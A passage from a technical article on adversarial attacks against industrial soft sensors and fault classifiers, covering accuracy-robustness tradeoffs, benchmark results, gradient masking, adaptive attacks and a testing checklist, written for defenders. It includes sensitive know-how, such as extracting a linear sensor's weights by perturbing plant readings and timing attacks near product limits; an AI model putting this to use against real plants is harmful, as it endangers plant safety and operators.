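With ε = 0.02, an attacker can raise one reading by 0.02 and lower the other by 0.02. This changes the difference by 0.04 and shifts the exact linear model's estimate by 0.4, which is more than the largest true value. When the true value is 0.3, the attacker can lower the estimate to −0.1.

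A model that always outputs zero has a worst-case error equal to the size of the true value, so at most 0.3. If the true values are spread evenly, its average worst-case error is 0.15, compared with 0.4 for the exact model. No model has a lower average worst-case error if positive and negative values are equally common. Each state with a difference of d has a counterpart with the same average temperature and a difference of −d, and an attacker can make both thermometers read that average in either state by moving each reading by at most 0.015. By the two-state argument, any model's worst-case errors in the two states add up to at least the gap between their true values, and the zero model's errors add up to exactly that gap.

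The zero model does not use the signal, and no model that matches its robustness can use any of it. When the true difference is zero, an attacker can produce any apparent difference up to 0.04, which covers the whole normal range. A model that is never wrong in that state must therefore output zero for all normal readings, which gives it a clean error of 0.15, the same as without a soft sensor.

If only the single largest error matters, the sensor can do a little better on clean data by moving the linear estimate 0.1 closer to zero and outputting zero when the estimate is within 0.1 of zero. Its clean error then averages 0.083, and its largest worst-case error is still 0.3. But its worst-case error is 0.3 in every state, while the zero model's is that high only at the extremes.

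Two thermocouples wired against each other avoid the problem because they measure the temperature difference directly, over a range of only 0.06 on the same scale. An error of 2% of that range shifts the estimate by 0.012. Subtracting the readings of two separate thermometers in software does not help, because both errors remain.

### When robustness costs almost nothing

Now suppose there is one reading x with a standard deviation of 1, and the primary variable equals x plus laboratory noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The budget ε is also 0.1. For a model with slope w, the clean error has a standard deviation of s = √((1 − w)² + 0.01), and its average size is about 0.8s. The adversarial training loss is therefore

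s² + 2εw × 0.8s + ε²w².

The adversarial loss is 0.0360 at the correct slope of 1 and falls to its minimum of 0.0358 at a slope of about 0.99. Using that slope raises the average squared error on clean data by only 1%. The benefit is also small, because the accurate model was already almost as robust as possible.

The two examples differ in the ratio of the largest shift the budget allows to the normal standard deviation of the estimate. This ratio is 0.1 for the single reading and 0.4/0.17, or 2.3, for the temperature difference. An engineer can calculate it from an existing linear soft sensor before deciding whether to train a robust one.

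### What regression theory predicts

Peng and Yang (2025) find that the part of the best achievable error due to the attack depends on how much the true relation between inputs and output changes within the attacker's reach. No defence can reduce this part, because it does not depend on the model.

Their theory also gives the attack size above which a defence has to change the fit. The method that achieves the best rate averages over nearby records, and it keeps the ordinary averaging width until the attack size r exceeds about n^(−1/(2β+d)), where n is the number of records, d the number of independent inputs and β the smoothness of the relation. With β = 1, the output changes at most in proportion to the input, and with β = 2, the slope also changes gradually. For 1,100 records whose readings vary in two directions, the threshold is 0.17 for β = 1 and 0.31 for β = 2. A budget of 0.05 on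 each of seven readings allows a change of length 0.13, which is below both thresholds. Up to unknown constants, the ordinary fit is then also the best fit under attack, so robustness does not reduce accuracy on clean data.

For a smooth relation, an attack can do harm well before a defence needs to change the fit. With β = 2, the attack starts to dominate the achievable error at a size of about n^(−2/(4+d)), or 0.10. Between 0.10 and 0.31, it raises the worst-case error of every method, but the usual amount of averaging is still right.

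This optimistic result assumes that the training inputs are spread over the whole range. Two thermometers that always agree to within 0.03 violate that assumption, and the temperature-difference example shows how much accuracy can be lost in such a case. Because plant readings are usually correlated, many soft sensors will probably lose more accuracy on clean data than the theory predicts.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested their kernel method on a public data set for predicting the age of abalone, a shellfish, from body measurements. Increasing the feature budget from 0.01 to 0.1 reduced accuracy on clean data but made the model more robust to attacks on the inputs, particularly when the attacker could change each input by up to 0.1. The kernel method was more robust than a model trained directly on altered inputs with a budget of 0.05, so the training method matters as well as the budget.

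The loss of clean accuracy also depends on whether a model must withstand every perturbation or only nearly all of them. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) examines linear regression with independent, normally distributed inputs. If the model must withstand every perturbation, a gap between robustness and clean accuracy remains however many inputs there are. If it may fail on some fixed fraction of perturbations, however small, the gap vanishes as the number of inputs grows. The effect of a random perturbation falls further below the worst case as inputs are added, but with only seven readings the advantage is modest. The weaker requirement suits random instrument errors but not attackers, who search for the perturbations that make the model fail.

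*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) proves that a sufficiently flexible robust classifier loses geometric accuracy of at most the order of √ε, where ε is the perturbation budget, so dividing the budget by four halves the limit. The loss is smaller if the boundary between the classes is known to have more structure. The result could apply to an alarm for off-specification product, but not to a numerical estimate.

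### The Tennessee Eastman benchmark

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, by Pozdnyakov and colleagues (2024), compares more defences on one process than any of the soft-sensor studies do. Its networks classify faults instead of estimating a quantity. The data come from an extended simulation of the Tennessee Eastman plant, with 100 runs of each of 28 faults and 2,000 time steps of 52 signals per run. Each network input is a window of 32 time steps. The signals are scaled to a standard deviation of 1, so ε = 0.1 is a tenth of a standard deviation, which is usually much less than a tenth of a signal's range.

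The three networks are a multilayer perceptron with 3.5 million weights, a recurrent network with 205,000 and a convolutional network with 152,000. Without attacks, their accuracies were 0.89, 0.91 and 0.90.

Pozdnyakov and colleagues used six attacks, with ε up to 0.3:

- random noise, which moves every value up or down by ε
- FGSM
- PGD
- DeepFool, which heads for the nearest class boundary
- the Carlini and Wagner attack, which searches for a small change that alters the label
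- a transfer attack that uses FGSM

The networks were vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. At ε = 0.015, PGD cut the convolutional network's accuracy to 0.55, while random noise of the same size left it at 0.89.

The five defences were adversarial training, an autoencoder that cleans the inputs, quantization, a gradient penalty, and defensive distillation, which trains a new network on the softened outputs of the original one. The team chose the settings using the convolutional network. The table gives that network's accuracy on clean data for each defence where the team reported it.

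| Defence | Setting | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.90 |
| Adversarial training | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 0.90 |
| | FGSM, ε from 0.015 to 0.3 | 0.78 |
| | PGD, ε = 0.1 | 0.78 |
| | PGD, ε from 0.015 to 0.3 | 0.77 |
| Autoencoder | Network unchanged | 0.75 |
| | Network retrained on the autoencoder's output | 0.77 |
| Quantization | 4 levels | 0.76 |
| | 32 levels | 0.82 |
| | 256 levels | 0.90 |
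| Quantization and FGSM training at ε = 0.1 | 32 levels | 0.79 |
| | 256 levels | 0.89 |

When accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.77, the network misclassifies 23% of the windows instead of 10%. Adversarial training with FGSM at a single strength avoided this loss but gave little protection. A network trained on attacks at ε = 0.1 was not protected at 0.05 or 0.2.

The failure at 0.2 is unsurprising, because those attacks lie outside the training budget. The failure at 0.05 is more surprising, because a network that withstood every change of up to 0.1 would also withstand smaller ones. But FGSM usually moves every value by the full ε, so the altered inputs used in training lie only at the corners of the perturbation set. The network probably learned to recognise changes of that size. Training with a range of strengths fixed the problem but lowered clean accuracy by 12 points.

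The next table shows the convolutional network's accuracy at ε = 0.15. The last column gives the lowest value in each row, which is the one that matters if the attacker can choose the attack.

| Defence | Noise | FGSM | Transfer | PGD | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Adversarial training (PGD, range) | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
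| Autoencoder | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Quantization (32 levels) | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Distillation | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Adversarial training and quantization | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.48 |

Broad adversarial training and the autoencoder lose the most clean accuracy, but broad adversarial training has the highest accuracy under the worst attack. The combined defence keeps nearly all of the clean accuracy, but its accuracy falls to 0.48 under PGD. The other two networks, the perceptron and the recurrent network, behaved similarly. At ε = 0.15, their lowest accuracy was 0.75 for both with adversarial training, 0.48 and 0.45 respectively with the combined defence, and 0.29 and 0.26 without a defence.

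These losses do not translate directly into soft-sensor errors. Each fault develops gradually from normal operation, so its early readings are nearly normal. By the two-state argument, a robust classifier must confuse some of these early states with normal operation. Each wrong label counts as a complete error, whereas a soft sensor would give a value somewhat too high or too low. The attacker also controls 32 × 52 = 1,664 values, while many soft sensors use only seven or eight readings.

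### Clean error in three soft-sensor studies

The next table compares errors on clean data in the silicon-crystal study by Guo, Chen and colleagues, the rotor study by Guo, Li and colleagues, and the fuel-injection study by Wong and colleagues. The rotor figures are averages over that study's four test sets.

| Sensor | Defence | Clean error before | Clean error after | Change in clean error | Change in error under attack |
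|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon crystal (MAE) | Domain-adaptive, HGAA examples | 0.0012 | 0.0010 | −17% | −65% |
| | Domain-adaptive, KGAA examples | 0.0012 | 0.0014 | +17% | −52% |
| | Ordinary adversarial training | 0.0012 | 0.0034 | +183% | −45% |
| Rotor (MAE) | Feature-anchored training | 0.0347 | 0.0350 | +1% | −47% |
| | Ordinary adversarial training | 0.0347 | 0.0370 | +7% | −24% |
| Fuel injection (MRE) | Targeted certified training | 6.61% | 6.53% | −1% | −22% |
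| | Random noise in training | 6.61% | 6.79% | +3% | −23% |
| | Certified training on all records | 6.61% | 10.78% | +63% | −64% |

The last column measures different things in different studies. For the silicon sensor it is the error under HGAA, and for the rotor sensor it is the average error over four attacks with small perturbations. Only the fuel-injection figures are exact worst-case errors, so only they cover untested attacks. In that study, the defence that reduces worst-case error the most also loses by far the most accuracy on clean data. The two studies by Guo's group report similar or larger gains with little or no loss of clean accuracy, but they measure those gains against particular attacks.

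### Claims that robustness came free

Three rows of the table show little or no loss of clean accuracy, and one of them shows a clear improvement. Guo, Chen and colleagues describe the silicon sensor's gain as slight. The published errors have only two significant digits, so the true reduction in error could be between 9% and 24%. With 200 independent test records, the standard error would be about 5% for each sensor's MAE and up to about 8% for the difference between two sensors. The real uncertainty is larger because neighbouring plant records resemble each other.

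The defended sensor also gets more training in this comparison. Domain-adaptive training starts from the finished undefended sensor and continues for up to 1,000 iterations, and half of the estimation loss comes from unaltered records. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the extra training on unaltered data. Training the undefended sensor for equally long on unaltered records alone would separate this effect from that of the defense.

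In the fuel-injection study, targeted training lowered the average clean error but raised it where accuracy matters most. The error fell by about 10% for fuel quantities below 0.4 of the maximum, but rose by 26% between 0.4 and 0.6, and by 10% to 13% in the targeted range above 0.6. Relative errors are largest at small quantities, so the gains there outweigh the losses elsewhere in the average.

Robustness can improve accuracy when the undefended model overfits. Peng and Yang show this in simulations in their 2026 paper on models that fit the training data exactly. They used several methods to fit 80 noisy records of a cubic curve, with one input between −2 and 2, and measured the squared error against the true curve. The attack could change the input by up to 0.05, or 1.25% of its range. The table gives medians over 100 repetitions.

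| Method | Clean error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial regression | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| The same, but within 0.3 of every training value | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Exact fit with a spiked kernel | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Copying the nearest record | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Exact fit by a large network | 0.823 | 2.639 |

Local polynomial regression is an ordinary smoothing method with no defence against attacks, but it is the most accurate of the five in both columns. Replacing the large network with any well-smoothed model would lower both the clean error and the error under attack. A defence that smooths the model could do the same, and so appear not to reduce clean accuracy. A fair test compares the defence with an undefended model that has first been tuned by ordinary means, such as early stopping and a weight penalty.

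The first two rows differ only at the training records, so their clean errors are identical, but under attack the second method's error is three times the first's. A plant therefore cannot tell from clean test data which of two such models is more robust.

### How often worst-case readings must occur

A robust sensor is less accurate on every normal record and more accurate on attacked ones, so its value depends on how often attacks happen. Let p be the share of records with worst-case readings, and assume that the readings in all other records are exact. In the fuel-injection study, the average relative errors in percent are

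standard training: 6.61(1 − p) + 45.63p,

robust training: 10.78(1 − p) + 16.51p.

Robust training raises the average error by 4.17 points on clean records and lowers it by 29.12 points on attacked ones. The robust and standard models therefore have the same average error when the fraction of records attacked is p = 4.17/(4.17 + 29.12), or 12.5%. Using the errors under PGD instead of the exact worst case gives 13.2%. Robust training thus reduces error overall only if worst-case readings occur more than about 13% of the time, or about three hours a day.

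Assuming exact readings is too generous, because instruments always have some noise. With random noise on all the other records, the standard sensor's error is 8.76% and the robust sensor's is 10.89%, and the break-even share falls to about 7%.

It also varies greatly with the fuel quantity. The next table gives, for each kind of training, the share of worst-case readings above which its average error is lower than that of standard training, assuming all other readings are exact.

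| True quantity (fraction of maximum) | Robust training | Targeted training |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 4% | Any share |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 9% | Any share |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 24% | 13% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 32% | 5% |
| Above 0.8 | 41% | 4% |
| All | 13% | Any share |

The 13% average depends heavily on the small quantities, where the standard sensor's worst-case relative error exceeds 100%. At the large quantities, which matter most for the engine, robust training would be worthwhile only if worst-case readings occurred at least a third of the time. Targeted training is the better choice there, and over all quantities its average error is lower than robust training's until p reaches 18%.

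For the Tennessee Eastman classifier, the same calculation with the lowest accuracies at ε = 0.15 gives a break-even of 23% for broad adversarial training and 6% for the combined defence. The combined defence protects much less, but its break-even is lower because it loses only 0.01 of clean accuracy.

Random instrument errors fall far short of these shares. In the invented debutanizer model, noise brings the estimate within a tenth of its worst shift about once in 1.8 million records. Operators concerned only with noise should therefore compare sensors by their error under noise, where the standard fuel sensor has a lower error than the robust one.

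### When rare large errors matter more

In an average, one estimate that is wrong by 46% counts the same as seven that are wrong by 6.6%. At many plants the single large error would be worse, because it can lead to a harmful control action, while a small error only makes operators keep the product a little purer than necessary.

If harm grows with the square of the error, the break-even share for the fuel sensor falls from 13% to about 4%. This figure is rough because it squares the average errors instead of averaging the squares. The share falls further if a large error causes an accident. Suppose an accident does as much harm as 100,000 percentage points of ordinary error, and every worst-case reading causes an accident with the standard sensor but not with the robust one. Robust training is then worthwhile if worst-case readings occur more than once in about 24,000 records, or once in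 250 days at one record every 15 minutes. Noise alone would still not justify it, because it produces only one near-worst case in 1.8 million records.

A deliberate attacker can wait until the true value is close to a limit, when a false estimate does the most harm. The share of attacked records is therefore a poor guide to the damage, since a few records in a year can account for all of it. The two-state bound also matters most near a limit. If half the gap between two similar states is larger than the margin to the limit, the plant needs another instrument, whatever the training method.

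A plant can also run the standard and robust sensors side by side, using the standard estimate when the two agree to within a tolerance T and the robust estimate otherwise. The error of the estimate in use then exceeds the robust sensor's error by at most T. With T equal to 10% of the true fuel quantity, the average error under attack is at most 16.5% + 10% = 26.5%, compared with up to 45.6% for the standard sensor alone. This bound holds even if the attacker knows about both sensors, because it follows from the robust sensor's proved worst-case error. On clean records, the plant incurs the robust sensor's extra error only when the two estimates differ by more than T.

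## Testing a defence against attacks it was not trained on

The guarantee for running two sensors side by side depends on a proved worst-case error. Most published defences have no such proof. They were tested only against a few chosen attacks, and the error those attacks caused is a lower bound on the worst case.

A defence can reduce the error an attack finds by making the sensor less sensitive, which helps the plant, or merely by making the attack search badly. A weaker attack therefore makes the defence look better. Suppose a sensor's worst-case error is 0.09 both with and without a defence. If an attack finds an error of 0.08 without the defence and 0.02 with it, the test shows a 75% improvement even though the worst-case error is unchanged.

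### Gradient masking

Gradient masking means that a defence hides useful gradients from an attack without making the model less sensitive. For example, suppose a soft sensor rounds a reading to the nearest multiple of 0.05 and multiplies the result by 0.6. The reading is 0.52, and an attack can change it by at most 0.02.

1. The reading rounds to 0.50, and still does after a tiny change, so the gradient is exactly zero.
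2. FGSM moves the reading by 0.02 times the sign of the gradient. The sign of zero is zero, so the reading stays at 0.52.
3. PGD repeats this calculation 20 times and also stays at 0.52. Both attacks report the clean error.
4. A reading of 0.54 is within the budget and rounds to 0.55, which shifts the estimate by 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03.

Without rounding, the largest shift would be 0.012. Rounding makes the sensor two and a half times as sensitive at this reading, yet FGSM and PGD find no perturbation that harms it. Estimating the slope by changing the reading slightly also fails unless the change is at least 0.005.

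Many plants process signals in ways that unintentionally mask gradients. Transmitters send readings in discrete steps, filters take the median of several values, and control systems clip readings to a permitted range. An engineer who attacks a soft sensor through this processing can get a reassuring result even if the sensor has no defence.

The Tennessee Eastman benchmark by Pozdnyakov and colleagues provides a clear example on process data. The table gives the accuracy of their multilayer perceptron, with and without distillation, at ε = 0.3, the largest perturbation budget they tested.

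| Attack | Undefended | Distilled |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| PGD | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| DeepFool | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Random noise | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Transfer attack | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.24 | 0.24 |

If the distilled model had been tested only with FGSM and PGD, it would have shown almost no loss from its clean accuracy of 0.89, but distillation gave no protection against three of the other attacks. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) notes that models with masked gradients often remain vulnerable to attacks that do not use gradients.

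### Adaptive attacks and the record in image models

An adaptive attack is a test attack designed with full knowledge of the defence and limited to the perturbation set that the defence is claimed to withstand. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) develops several techniques for such attacks.

One of these techniques is BPDA, the shortcut that Nikolakis and Catti used on their hot-forming purifier. In the rounding example, BPDA leaves the rounding out when calculating the gradient but keeps it when calculating the estimate. The gradient is then 0.6, so the attack raises the reading to 0.54 and finds the shift of 0.03. Athalye and colleagues found that leaving such a step out of both calculations made the attack far weaker or useless. In the rounding example, this would make a fall of 0.02 in the reading look as harmful as a rise, although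 the fall would not change the real sensor's estimate.

If a defence is random, the attack averages the gradient over many random draws. If a denoiser repeats its calculation many times, the gradient through it can vanish or explode, so the attack instead searches directly among inputs that the denoiser leaves unchanged. For a denoiser that projects readings onto a plant's usual correlations, these inputs are the readings that already fit the correlations.

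Athalye and colleagues applied these techniques to nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were reported to withstand an attacker with full access to the model, but none had a proof of robustness. Seven relied on masked gradients. Under the new attacks, accuracy fell to 9% or less for six of these seven and to 55% for the other. The adversarial training of Madry and colleagues did not rely on masking and kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

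Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past thirteen more published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), even though the designers had tried adaptive tests. A designer has to rule out every attack, because a single successful one is enough to defeat the defence.

The standard for an adequate test has since risen. By 2026, Wang, Zheng and colleagues listed BPDA as ineffective against diffusion-based purifiers, so a purifier that withstands BPDA may still be weak.

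### How the industrial studies tested their defences

The next table compares the tests in several studies from the earlier sections. KGAA and HGAA are the two attacks that steer the soft sensor's estimate towards that of a mechanism model.

| Study | Attacks used in training | Attacks used in testing | Test examples recomputed on the defended model? | Attacker knew the defence? | Range of ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
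| Silicon crystal, Guo, Chen and colleagues | HGAA or KGAA, on a substitute | HGAA, KGAA, IDAO, RNAA | Not reported; one set per attack | No | Not reported; step sizes imply at most 0.05 |
| Rotor, Guo, Li and colleagues | Small perturbations; attack not named in abstract or tables | IDAO, KGAA, HGAA, KAGAN | Not stated in abstract or tables; one set per attack | Not stated in abstract or tables | "Small" and "large"; no values in abstract or tables |
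| Tennessee Eastman classifiers, Pozdnyakov and colleagues | FGSM or PGD | Random noise, FGSM, PGD, DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner, transfer | Apparently yes | Knew the network; not reported for the quantizer and autoencoder | 0.015 to 0.3 standard deviations |
| Hot forming, Nikolakis and Catti | None | FGSM, PGD, and one adaptive PGD test | Only in the adaptive test | Only in the adaptive test | 1% to 3% of range; adaptive result at 3% |
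| Fuel injection, Wong and colleagues | None; trained on a proved bound | Random noise, PGD, exact solver | Yes | Yes | One setting: 1% and 0.1% for the two instruments |
| Wind power, Min and colleagues | Momentum FGSM on the forecaster | The same attack, direct and from a substitute | No | No | 0.01 to 0.21 |
| Zero-shot soft sensor, *A zero shot soft sensor modeling approach* | Adversarial examples, type not named in abstract | Sensor faults | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not stated in abstract |

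The "Apparently yes" for the Tennessee Eastman classifiers is inferred from the distilled network's results. FGSM examples computed on the undefended network would probably have hurt the distilled network, as the transfer attack did. The distilled network's score instead stayed flat at 0.88, which suggests that the team computed the gradients on the distilled network itself.

The hot-forming team averaged gradients over five random draws in their adaptive test. This probably made little difference, because their one-step purifier uses a deterministic update. They acknowledge that they did only limited testing against adaptive attackers.

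Among the regression models, only the fuel sensor was clearly tested against attacks recomputed on the finished model. The soft-sensor studies also leave out some published attacks. Guo, Li and colleagues cite a mirror output attack from 2024 and a diffusion-based attack from 2026, but neither is among the four attacks in their results.

### Stored examples in the silicon and rotor studies

The silicon-crystal study almost certainly tested every version of the sensor on the same stored attack examples. Guo, Chen and colleagues define each altered test set by the original records and the attack's name, without mentioning which version of the sensor is being tested. HGAA and KGAA use only the substitute network and the mechanism model, which the defence does not change. The study describes feeding the altered records to the trained sensor and does not mention a new substitute or new examples.

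Stored adversarial examples give the defended versions an advantage, because the attack searched for weaknesses in a substitute model of the undefended sensor. The defended sensor may have different weaknesses after training, and an attacker who faced it would fit a new substitute to it.

The perturbations may also be smaller than the budget. Twenty steps of 0.0025 move a reading by 0.05 only if every step goes in the same direction. Successive KGAA gradients pointed in partly opposite directions, so many readings probably moved back and forth and ended up well under 0.05 from where they started.

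Each attack's error is a lower bound on a sensor's worst-case error, so even a test on stored examples is more informative if it compares the highest error for each sensor. The undefended sensor's highest error was 0.0114, under IDAO. The highest error was 0.0044 for domain-adaptive training on HGAA examples, 0.0036 for the same method on KGAA examples, and 0.0056 for ordinary adversarial training. By this measure, the KGAA version is the most robust, although the HGAA version is preferred in the study.

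Guo, Chen and colleagues give less weight to IDAO. Without it, the highest errors are 0.0041 for the undefended sensor, 0.0040 for ordinary adversarial training, 0.0036 for the KGAA version and 0.0031 for the HGAA version. Ordinary adversarial training barely reduces the error. The HGAA version reduces it most, by 24%, compared with 65% under the attack it was trained on.

The rotor study is less clear about whether the team recomputed the attacks for each network. Its tables list one set of altered records per attack and give all three networks' errors on it, which fits the reuse of stored examples. The two adversarially trained networks, unlike the undefended one, had smaller errors on altered records than on normal ones. That also fits reuse, because an attack computed to increase a network's own error should not reduce it. But KGAA and HGAA are designed to produce estimates close to the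 mechanism model's, so they could lower the error even if the team recomputed them.

### Whether a plant attacker would have the model

Guo, Chen and colleagues, who designed these defences, reasonably argue that an attacker usually does not know a soft sensor's structure or weights and must work from a substitute. A transfer test may therefore represent real attacks better than a test that gives the attacker full access. They add that transferred attacks tend to produce less plausible and more erratic estimates on the real sensor, which makes the attacks easier to detect.

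An example with correlated readings supports this reply. The soft sensor described earlier has weights of 3 and −2 on the debutanizer's two bottom thermometers, which always agree. An eavesdropper who records the readings and estimates can learn only that the weights sum to 1. A substitute model trained on these records might have weights of 0.5 and 0.5, and its worst attack raises both readings by 0.02, which shifts the real estimate by 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.02. The true worst case moves the readings by 0.02 in opposite directions and shifts the estimate by 0.10, but the eavesdropper cannot discover this from records in which the thermometers always agree.

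But an attacker has to be able to change readings, not only record them, and can use this ability to find the weakness. Raising the first thermometer alone by 0.02 moves the estimate by 0.06. A linear sensor with seven weights and an offset has eight unknowns, and its estimates contain no laboratory noise, so an intruder who adds small, independent changes to the readings and sees the estimates can solve for all eight after eight records. At one record every 15 minutes, this takes two hours, and each change can stay well within the budget.

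A network takes longer to copy. The silicon sensor has about 6,000 weights, and a plant that produces an estimate every 15 minutes would take about two months to supply that many records. But an attacker might not need all the weights, because a rough copy can be enough to find harmful directions. The weights would also fit in a file of about 24 kilobytes, which an attacker could get from an insider or a stolen backup.

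In the Tennessee Eastman tests, lacking access to the model didn't weaken the attacks much, except on the recurrent network. Pozdnyakov and colleagues trained a substitute on a network's inputs and outputs, then used FGSM on the substitute to generate attacks on the original. At ε = 0.15, this transfer attack cut the undefended perceptron's accuracy to 0.39, while PGD with full access cut it to 0.46. The transfer attack was slightly weaker than PGD on the convolutional network (0.40 against 0.36) and much weaker on the recurrent network (0.43 against 0.26). The team considers this kind of attack the easiest to carry out and potentially the most dangerous.

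A transfer test is realistic only if the substitute is trained to imitate the defended sensor, on data that includes records with altered readings. The test also needs more than one substitute, because Gungor and colleagues found in tests on aircraft-engine networks that attacks built on a substitute trained on different data can do more damage than attacks built on one trained on the target's own data.

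The other part of the reply concerns plausibility. If operators reject any estimate more than τ away from the mechanism model's output m, every estimate that they accept satisfies

|f(x′) − y| ≤ |f(x′) − m| + |m − y| ≤ τ + |m − y|.

The check limits the damage to τ plus the mechanism model's error. This bound holds for any soft sensor, defended or not, as long as the attacker cannot alter the mechanism model's inputs.

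In the silicon results, the undefended sensor's estimates under HGAA differed from the mechanism model's output by 0.0002 on average, and their error was 0.0031. If both figures come from the same 200 records, the mechanism model's own average error must lie between 0.0029 and 0.0033. HGAA made the sensor's estimates nearly match those of a less accurate model, so their error mostly measures that model's inaccuracy. A better test of plausible attacks would maximise the error among all altered readings whose estimates stay within τ of m.

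Worst-case tests are also useful where no attacker exists. Wong and colleagues say their fuel sensor may never receive a worst-case input in practice. They use the worst-case error as a performance specification, which gives the largest error the sensor can make for any combination of instrument errors within the budget.

### A checking procedure for a soft sensor

The following procedure suits a soft sensor with a numerical output and a modest number of readings.

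1. **Fix the perturbation set first.** Choose a budget for each raw instrument reading before seeing any results, and write down any limits that alarms or operators impose.

2. **Treat the whole installation as one function F.** Include scaling, filters, window features, rounding, the denoiser, the network and any bias correction. If a detector switches to a substitute estimate, include the switch, and search for altered readings that cause a large error whether or not the detector reacts.

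3. **Search for the highest and lowest estimate separately.** An attack on the squared error starts in the direction in which the estimate already errs and can get stuck there. Suppose F(x) = x up to x = 0.505 and is constant above it. The reading is 0.50, the true value is 0.499 and ε is 0.05. The squared-error gradient raises the reading, and the error stops growing at 0.006. Lowering the reading gives an error of 0.049, eight times as large. Maximising and minimising F directly finds both, and needs the true value only to calculate the error afterwards.

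4. **Use enough steps and several random starts.** The steps should add up to at least 2ε, so that a reading can cross its whole allowed interval. Nikolakis and Catti's 20 steps of ε/10 just meet this condition, and Wong and colleagues' 10 steps of a quarter of the budget exceed it. Keep adding steps until the error stops growing. Athalye and colleagues needed between 100 and 10,000.

5. **Recompute every attack through the finished installation.** Use exact gradients through a denoiser that has them, BPDA for rounding and similar steps, and averaged gradients for random components.

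6. **Add a search without gradients.** Seven readings that each move up or down by their full budget give only 2⁷ = 128 combinations, which an engineer can test exhaustively. For a linear or monotonic sensor, these include the exact worst case. For other networks, add random points inside the set and start PGD from the worst of them. Random points alone are less effective. For the invented linear model of the debutanizer, the largest shift among 1,000 random draws is typically about 0.033, three quarters of the true 0.044.

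7. **Add transfer attacks.** Fit several substitutes to the defended installation's own estimates, including its estimates for altered readings.

8. **Vary the budget and the set of altered instruments.** Test each instrument alone over its full range, each pair over a smaller range, and all instruments over the smallest. With seven readings, there are 7 single instruments and 21 pairs. For a sensor that reads a time window, also test constant offsets and slow ramps, which a filter or a limit on the rate of change may let through.

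9. **Keep the largest error for each record across all attacks, then average.** Suppose one attack causes errors of 0.10 and 0.02 on two records, and another causes 0.02 and 0.10. Each attack averages 0.06, but an attacker who can choose between them achieves 0.10 on both. Report the largest errors as well as the average, because a few records near a product limit can matter most.

10. **Verify exactly where the network is small enough.** A solver then gives the worst case itself, and no stronger attack can overturn the result.

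Testing a range of perturbation budgets matters especially for a defence that combines a detector with training, as Guo, Li and colleagues' does. An attacker would try perturbations small enough to escape the detector but too large for the training to protect against. The test should therefore increase ε gradually through that range at each detector threshold the plant might use.

Steps 3 to 6 take little computation for a typical soft sensor. With two directions, ten random starts and 100 steps, each record needs 2,000 gradient computations, so 400 records need 800,000. An ordinary computer can finish these in minutes for a network with 6,000 weights.

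### Checking the attack itself

An attack can fail because of masked gradients, a bad step size or a programming error. Running it on a linear sensor catches some of these problems, because the attack should change the prediction by exactly ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masked gradients in classifiers, most of which also apply to regression. The next table shows where four of these signs appear in the Tennessee Eastman results.

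| What should hold for any model | Violation |
|---|---|
| Many steps do at least as much damage as one | Recurrent network with quantization, ε = 0.15: accuracy 0.50 under FGSM, 0.71 under PGD |
| Gradient attacks do at least as much damage as random changes | The same network: 0.68 under random noise, 0.71 under PGD |
| Full access does at least as much damage as a substitute | Distilled perceptron, ε = 0.15: 0.38 under the transfer attack, 0.88 under PGD |
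| Damage never shrinks as ε grows | Perceptron with quantization, under PGD: 0.53 at ε = 0.09, 0.74 at 0.12, 0.38 at 0.15 |

The last violation could be a misprint, but 0.74 cannot be the true worst-case accuracy. Every altered input allowed at ε = 0.09 is also allowed at 0.12, so accuracy under the best attack cannot rise between those budgets. By contrast, the perceptron's accuracy after broad adversarial training stayed between 0.71 and 0.77 under all six attacks at every budget and never rose as ε grew.

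The fifth sign is that an attack with no limit on its size still fails on some inputs. Such an attack should leave a classifier with no correct answers. A regression model has no equivalent endpoint, but past records can provide one. If the inputs run from 0 to 1 and ε is 1, every test record lies in the perturbation set of every other, so the attack should move any record's estimate at least as far as the highest and lowest estimates in the test set. If those estimates run from 0.1 to 0.9 and the attack cannot raise a record's estimate above 0.6, the attack has failed on that record.

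Even when the budget ε is small, two records that differ by at most ε in every reading are allowed alterations of each other. The difference between the soft sensor's estimate for the second record and the true value for the first is therefore a lower bound on the first record's worst-case error. Comparing 400 test records with 10,000 training records takes four million comparisons and no gradients. An attack is too weak if the error it finds for some record is smaller than that record's bound.

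For a numerical output, a tester can also check that the attack error on each record is never lower than its clean error. An attack program can guarantee this by keeping the input with the largest error so far, including the starting point. A second check is that, at very small budgets, the shift in a smooth network's estimate grows in proportion to ε, at a rate equal to the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. A shift that stays at zero and then jumps indicates that rounding or some other step is hiding the gradient.

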